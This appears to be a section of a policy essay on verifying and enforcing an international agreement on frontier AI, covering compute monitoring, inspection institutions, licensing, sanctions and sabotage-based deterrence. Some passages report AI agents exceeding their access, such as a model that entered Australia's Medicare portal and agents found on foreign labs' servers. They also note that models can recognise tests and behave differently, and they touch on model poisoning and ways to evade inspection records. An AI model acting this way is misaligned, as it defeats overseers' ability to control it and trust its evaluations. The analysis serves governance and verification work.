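The alternative is to put separate devices around the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It works in three steps:

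1. The gateway computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data that enters or leaves.
2. The inspector receives the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

If the operator has changed the data, it will no longer match its fingerprint. The operator can also watch the line to the inspector and confirm that it carries only fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway makes it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building, provided that guards also stop people from carrying it out on a disk, but it doesn't directly stop the training.

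Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the cables that connect chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but slow ones to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. They also estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think the most complete monitoring would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware beside the chips.

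### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose an interval at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result matches the copy saved at its end. They do this in a small data centre that both sides guard, so that the inspectors can trust the machines and the developer can control what information leaves.

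Two machines rarely produce identical numbers, so the inspectors have to allow small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about checking commercial AI services, sets a tolerance that depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Someone could try to hide cheating within that tolerance or invent records that pass, so Baker and colleagues want further tests for forged data and code. Cryptographic proofs could give stronger guarantees, but they still take too much computation for routine use on large models, according to *OVIG* (2026).

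Checking a random sample of records is an effective way to detect falsification. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This chance barely depends on the total number of records. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that falsified 0.1% of its records.

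However, a sample of declared work cannot include work the developer left out. To detect undeclared work, inspectors can use power meters and other sensors to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its declared work accounts for 6.5 million. At the speed assumed above, the other 700,000 chip-hours are enough for 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run at the strictest proposed limit could therefore fit within a gap of less than 10%. Baker and colleagues accept that such sensors are imprecise and would suit rules that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work.

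### People who know

A large secret project also needs its staff to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. An employee could then report a false declaration without seeking out a foreign official. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions between their accounts.

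Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission by recruiting sources, intercepting messages and breaking into networks. But their governments may be unwilling to reveal how they learned of a violation, which makes it harder to convince other countries that it happened.

These methods are the quickest to set up and the most useful for checking a ban on research, since research may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests also checking monitored chips by looking for new methods in training runs and scanning the questions people put to AI models. Scanning questions would be very intrusive, and neither check would reveal work on unmonitored machines. As AI agents take over more of the research, secret projects may need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

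### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine the strongest methods into six layers. Each layer, if complete, would cover all four ways of cheating by itself, so any one could in principle detect a violation that the other five missed.

| Layer | What it might catch if the others failed | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that does not match the chips' own signed records | Basic versions exist, but secure ones may require new chips |
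| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | A simple gateway might take months to demonstrate, while full coverage needs new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work cannot explain | Simple sensors may suffice, but reliable methods of analysis are missing |
| Whistleblower programmes | A project that one of its own staff wants to expose | Governments could start soon |
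| Interviews | A project whose staff cannot keep their story straight | Governments could start soon |
| National intelligence | A project that the state hides from all inspectors | Already in use, with unknown effectiveness |

To deal with hidden data centres, the two layers that use separate devices also need either chip tracking or servers that stop working unless they have permission to run. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, cameras and inspections as supplementary ways to detect hidden sites, because a determined state could evade them even if inspectors used them well.

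They give no date for the whole system. Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, but that more physical access could often make up for missing technology. The work from 2026 brings location checks closer, and perhaps a first gateway. It helps much less with the hardest problem, securing chips and sensors against a government that owns the building they are in. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors and informants.

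### When the checks fail together

Suppose that three checks each have a 0.5 probability of catching a violation. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so together they would catch seven violations out of eight.

But checks can all miss the same violations. Suppose three checks each catch half of all violations, but 20% of violations are invisible to all three, for example because they happen at a site missing from the chip register on which all three rely. Each check must then catch 62.5% of the visible violations, so the three together miss 0.375³, or about 5%, of those. Including the invisible ones, they miss about 24% of all violations (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.053).

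| Violations that all three checks are bound to miss | Chance of missing a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the second row, even a hundred more checks with the same blind spot could not bring the figure below 20%. Three of the six layers share a blind spot, because a small and loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies at once. Adding a power meter to those three would help more than adding another way of questioning staff.

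More checks also produce more false alarms. If three independent checks each give a false alarm in 5% of inspections, about 14% of inspections will have at least one. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by first asking for clarification, then, if necessary, investigating more closely and temporarily shutting down the suspect chips.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors missed

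Inspections can fail if they cover only what a country declares. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked the nuclear sites and materials that Iraq had declared, and it missed a secret weapons programme, even though part of it was at a site inspectors regularly visited. Avellar and Grunewald note that the agency later began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole. It also often relies on tips from national intelligence agencies.

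Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar record. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons under international supervision. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. The convention lets members demand short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to accuse each other even when they have the right to inspect.

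Watching a factory gate has worked better. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk checking what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This method would suit chip factories too.

AI is harder to inspect in other respects. Inspectors can find traces of uranium on a cloth wiped across a wall, but a training run leaves no such traces, and a finished model fits on a few disks. Even good evidence may not settle a dispute. In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

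### A permitted model that disobeys

Even with perfect control of chips, countries would learn little about the risk of losing control of a model. The model that entered Australia's Medicare portal might have passed every hardware check, because a declared data centre can train and run a model that later acts outside its limits. Inspectors can estimate from compute how much training a model has had, but they have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

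Inspectors who test a model first need to know that it is the right one. Baker and colleagues point out that testing a public product is not enough, because this misses models that a company uses internally, and a dishonest company might recognise the inspectors and give them special treatment. A fingerprint of the model's parameters could show that the tested model is the one in use. Confidential computing could hide the model from the inspectors and their questions from the developer. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of these techniques to be available soon, though perhaps not secure against a powerful state. They were less hopeful about the tests themselves, because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage.

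One difficulty is that tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, inspectors can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in 1,000. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion among billions of runs. To show that such an event happens less than once in a billion runs, inspectors would need about three billion clean tests.

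The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test, which is doubtful because models can often recognise tests. A failed test is therefore much better evidence than a passed one. Inspectors could make tests look more like ordinary work, for instance by using real tasks from the company's records, but they could not be sure that this had worked. They would also have to test the model with its usual tools, both alone and in a team of agents.

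Records of real use avoid part of this problem. If a gateway recorded digital fingerprints of all of a data centre's traffic, inspectors could later use them to help establish what an agent sent to a foreign ministry. But the inspectors would have to know which traffic to ask for.

For now, inspectors under a treaty could more realistically verify precautions than obedience. They can check whether a developer tested the same model it uses, isolated its hacking exercises and kept complete logs. They can also order a drill and time how long staff take to stop every copy of an agent. The drill wouldn't measure how long staff take to notice that something is wrong, which was the slowest part of most of the 2026 incidents.

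## Who would run and enforce an international regime?

Inspections and drills need an organisation to carry them out and governments that will act on the results. No such organisation exists for frontier AI. Most researchers propose adapting one from another field. A 2023 review cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) found seven kinds of institution among the proposals. Governments would also have to decide how to respond to a country that stays out or cheats, and suggestions range from withholding chips to bombing data centres.

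### Four models

Four of the models would work in different ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits the national authorities that regulate airlines. CERN is a physics laboratory that European governments own jointly. A club of states would offer its members chips or access to markets if they followed common safety rules.

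| Model | What its staff would do in a normal week | What power it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | Visit data centres, check chips and records, and draft standards | A right to enter companies' sites |
| Auditor of regulators, like ICAO | Check whether national authorities apply common rules | Access to the regulators' files, and members that respond to a bad audit |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Train and study frontier models | Money, chips and probably a monopoly on the largest training runs |
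| Club of states | Certify countries and control sales to the rest | Control of something that outsiders need |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a detailed plan for an inspectorate. Like the IAEA, the inspectorate would set standards, monitor compliance and help members benefit from the technology. It would start small, comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and try out audits of data centres later. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards that covered only research and small power reactors. Now 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it.

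The nuclear inspection system is a poor model for deciding which countries to inspect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, the AI equivalents of the nuclear powers that the IAEA mostly leaves alone.

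Belfield replies to three other criticisms. Some critics say that governments disagree about the danger, and he answers that tests of new models will supply evidence. Others say that inspectors cannot count software, and he answers that training requires huge facilities. Others call the IAEA a failure, and he answers that it is remarkably successful by most assessments. His first answer has held up worst, because he expected the AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and they have not. His second answer still works fairly well for training, but it does not help inspectors find copies of a finished model.

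The IAEA's duty to promote nuclear energy gives poorer countries a reason to join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) presents the agency's mix of inspections and technical assistance as a model for AI. But assistance can spread the capabilities that inspectors are trying to contain. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An agency with a mandate to promote frontier AI would also be poorly suited to enforcing a halt.

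An international body that audited national regulators would need access to fewer secrets, because it would mainly examine how governments supervise companies. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for such a body, which would certify whole jurisdictions. ICAO, which audits governments' oversight of aviation, cannot ground an aircraft, but other countries act on its findings. In 2015, after its auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight of airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand then re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

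Aviation auditors work from detailed standards that draw on decades of accident investigations, but AI auditors would have little to work from because there is no agreed way to measure human oversight of agents. The United States also has no federal AI licensing authority for them to audit.

A joint laboratory would do little to end a race unless it replaced the competing projects. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies start with a pilot, increase their investment gradually and then absorb the remaining projects. They would seek agreements with adversaries only in the last phase, so until then China might see the laboratory as a rival. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, but an AI laboratory would have to keep its best models secret, and every army would want them. ITER, an experimental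 fusion reactor in France, shows that the United States, China and Russia can build something together, but slowly. They signed the ITER agreement in 2006, and under the 2024 schedule research will not start until 2034.

Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty would have one agency conduct research on powerful AI and enforce the compute limit, so the agency would be judging its own work in deciding when to lift the limit. The agency would not exist when the treaty took effect, because members would only promise to negotiate its creation.

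A club is the easiest to start without everyone's agreement. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. It also paid poorer members to switch to safer chemicals, so the trade restrictions were not the only reason countries joined.

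Countries without chip industries could use access to their markets as leverage instead. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could admit only AI agents that meet certain standards. Some countries may be interested, since Canada and 19 others jointly called for stronger oversight of AI in September 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). But a group of such countries would have the least influence over those that can do without it, such as the United States, which designs most of the leading chips, and China, which is building its own chip industry.

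*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that many researchers reject copying any single institution and prefer to combine functions from several. In a workable combination, one body might write standards and audit national regulators, while inspectors visit only the largest data centres. Chip exporters could then use the audits to decide whom to supply.

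### Licensing developers

Standards would have more force if a developer needed a licence to train or release a frontier model. Bengio urged this on the Security Council. Without a licence system, a regulator usually has to show that a company broke a rule. With one, the company has to satisfy the regulator before it may go ahead. Belfield's plan for national rules shows how this could work:

1. Before a large training run, the developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants already have to do this.
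2. The developer shows that it can protect the model from theft. On a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, no company had reached level 3 in 2024, the level at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.
3. Independent experts test the model during and after training, while the data centre reports how it is using its chips.
4. The regulator decides whether the developer may release the model, and under what conditions.

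The licence has to begin with training because companies use powerful models internally. The model that entered Australia's Medicare portal was internal, so a licence required only for public release would not have covered it.

Sam Altman came close to endorsing the principle when, according to Xinhua, he told the Council that companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. The disagreement is over who should judge that evidence. The US government rejects compulsory licences, so for now American companies judge it themselves.

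National governments could issue the licences under a common standard and recognise each other's decisions, as they largely do for aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and other countries relied heavily on the result. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the EU regulator did its own review before letting it fly again. An AI agreement should therefore let a country quickly suspend its recognition of a foreign licence. It would also need outside auditors to examine how licensing authorities reached their decisions.

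Bengio also wants compulsory liability insurance. Insurers could charge careless developers more, but they have little data on accidents caused by AI agents, and no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes. Licensing may also protect large companies from competition. Belfield argues that compliance would cost little compared with a frontier training run, but this holds only if licences are required for just the largest runs. A threshold as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would reach much smaller developers. Licensing also does little to stop someone from training a model in secret.

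### Chips and sanctions

If a government refuses to license its developers or hides a project, other countries can withhold chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its aim was to slow a rival, not to reward safe behaviour. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. An offer of chips in return for following safety rules is less persuasive if a country can get the chips through a trade deal instead.

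Withholding chips also takes effect slowly. A country keeps the chips it already has, so an embargo would hinder its next data centre more than a training run already under way. Smuggling weakens the embargo further.

Economic sanctions have a mixed record. They helped bring Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but Iran exceeded those limits after the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The largest economies can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and within a month China and the United States had agreed on a truce. Sanctions would probably work better on a medium-sized country that hosts a secret data centre than on the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

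### Protective action in the 2025 draft

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed enforcement procedure. A member that suspects another of cheating asks for an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and clarify within five days. If doubts remain, the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can order a challenge inspection. The accused country must then open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

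The Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites, and this procedure would fail when it was most needed. Each would still have its own intelligence and all the data that the treaty's technical body collects. But if either concluded that the other was cheating, the treaty would leave it few options besides acting alone.

Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it will stop. It may not seek territory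 or a change of government. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured action, and the Council reviews each case afterwards.

Scher and colleagues put all this in writing because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and because a written clause can set limits that an unspoken threat lacks. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It is hard to imagine China treating an American strike on one of its data centres as lawful enforcement, even if it had signed an agreement allowing one.

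The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack. Members can agree to tolerate such strikes, but the article also covers countries that never joined, and a treaty cannot take away their rights without their consent.

Scher and colleagues mention less violent options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their permission. Or members could place important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left the treaty. Any of these would be far better than an air strike. But a government could use its switch to win an unrelated dispute, and hackers would try to gain control of it.

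### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think that rivals would restrain each other even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

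1. A country that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate all the others and perhaps disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals would therefore not wait for it to succeed.
3. They would be able to stop it, because frontier AI needs large, vulnerable data centres.
4. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try.

The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says something like this may be the default, because fear of sabotage could lead governments to avoid provocative projects even without a formal agreement.

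The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under MAIM, a rival would instead strike before a project succeeded. The rival would not need to prove who had attacked whom, and the threat might deter even if nobody could trace the sabotage.

### Can rivals see the danger coming?

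Deterrence requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assume. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly argues that great powers probably would not recognise the critical threshold before someone crossed it. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model.

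Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. It could threaten other targets, such as factories, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and that security at most laboratories is lax. That may be enough to begin with, but spies can be wrong, and an error could lead to an attack.

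Keeping AI projects visible and vulnerable to rivals also conflicts with good security. Under MAIM, governments should not protect their projects so heavily that rivals see this as a drastic escalation. But a licence would require strong protection, because thieves could misuse a stolen model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

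### Where is the line?

Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people, as an example of a red line. MIRI objects that waiting until then would be very late, and that companies will approach the line gradually. Each new model will do a little more of the research, MIRI argues, and no single step will seem worth a war. METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold, but no government is publicly known to have treated this as a reason for sabotage.

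Hendrycks and Khoja say that the process would take months or years, not days, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a company could automate its research without anyone outside knowing. Rivals would then be unsure both where the line was and whether it had been crossed.

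MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor this limit more easily, but the world would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. MIRI's later draft treaty, from 2025, takes a similar approach.

### Would sabotage stop a project or start a war?

After an attack, developers can usually restore the last good copy of the model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips at the start of a 90-day training run, the remaining chips could finish in about 101 days. In the exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them.

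The threat of sabotage may also give a government little incentive to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a short lead into a decisive one. They add that threats would help even against a determined rival, because it would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence, but it lowers the aim from preventing superintelligence to slowing it down.

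Escalation is the most serious worry. The argument Delaney reviews in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure behind frontier training. A government hit by such a strike might not stop to consider whether its purpose was limited. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics really object to the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other with or without MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least makes each step easier to interpret. They are right that the temptation would exist anyway, but the two governments would have to talk to agree on a ladder, and they have not even announced that their incident channel works.

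The break-ins of 2026 suggest that a state could be wrongly blamed for sabotage. If governments expected sabotage, a laboratory that found a foreign AI agent on its servers would probably assume that a state had sent it, even if the agent was only looking for help with a test. Sabotage could also make loss of control more likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model) as a possible method, and a poisoned model might behave dangerously rather than just fail.

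Both sides of this debate want better verification. Hendrycks and Khoja think threats could help bring it about, because governments will not accept inspectors without a strong reason. MAIM seems more useful as a warning about what governments may do without an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### Agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building some of the enforcement into the agents themselves. Such an agent would obey the government that uses it, unless an instruction would break a designated treaty. Suppose a treaty bans two countries' agents from entering each other's power networks. If a general ordered an agent to map the other country's grid from the inside, the agent would refuse, so enforcing the ban would not depend on catching the general afterwards.

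The article describes three benefits. Governments would need less intrusive monitoring of how other governments use their agents. Promises to share the gains from AI would be harder to abandon. Agents would also be less likely to exploit loopholes, whether or not a government had told them to. The treaties could also forbid agents from sending one another hidden messages or running AI research too fast for people to control.

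This would require several things that do not yet exist:

- **Reliable obedience.** The agent has to keep to the treaty during long tasks and when a person tries to talk it out of doing so.
- **An agreed way to read the text.** Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the reader considers the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. An agent would have to judge, for instance, whether a power company's public website is part of its network. States could write special rules of interpretation or set up a tribunal for such questions.
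- **Clear responsibility.** The law should settle which state answers for an agent, though the article thinks the system could work without this.
- **Proof.** Each government needs evidence that the other's agents really are treaty-following and that it has no others.

Proving compliance may be the hardest part, because inspectors would have to check which model runs on which chips. A government could show them an obedient agent and use a different one for espionage.

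The 2026 incidents also show that AI agents are far from reliably obedient. An agent that ignores its operator's limits could ignore a treaty as well, so the proposal depends on progress in alignment and cannot replace it. The proposal is more promising for cases where a government orders a loyal agent to break the rules. The article also does not cover agents that private companies use.

### Who would restrain the enforcer?

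A body strong enough to stop a superpower's AI project could do a lot of harm if the wrong people controlled it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that the industry could capture it. This could happen gradually, since the companies have most of the experts and the data, and a regulator who hopes to work for one of them later may be reluctant to offend it. The paper also warns that poorer countries might have to use verification systems they could not govern.

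Powerful members can capture an agency too. In April 2002 the members of the chemical weapons organisation dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, under strong American pressure. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back. States can also use inspections as cover for espionage. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

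Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They suggest general safeguards such as joint control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Under the specific safeguards in their draft, inspectors may not take storage devices or data away from a training site, both the accused country and its accuser must approve the team for a challenge inspection, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Any member can also complain that protective action has been misused. But the Executive Council handles these complaints, so a small country that suffered an unjustified American strike would need American agreement to get a ruling against the strike.

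Bengio told the Security Council that the world needs "true scientific independence from the companies". An agency could become more independent of them by paying well enough to recruit its own experts and by barring those experts from taking jobs with developers for some years after they leave. It could also separate the staff who write the standards from those who inspect, and not train frontier models itself. Independence from governments would be harder to secure. In the 2025 draft, only the members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget, so either the United States or China could cripple the agency by withholding its share.
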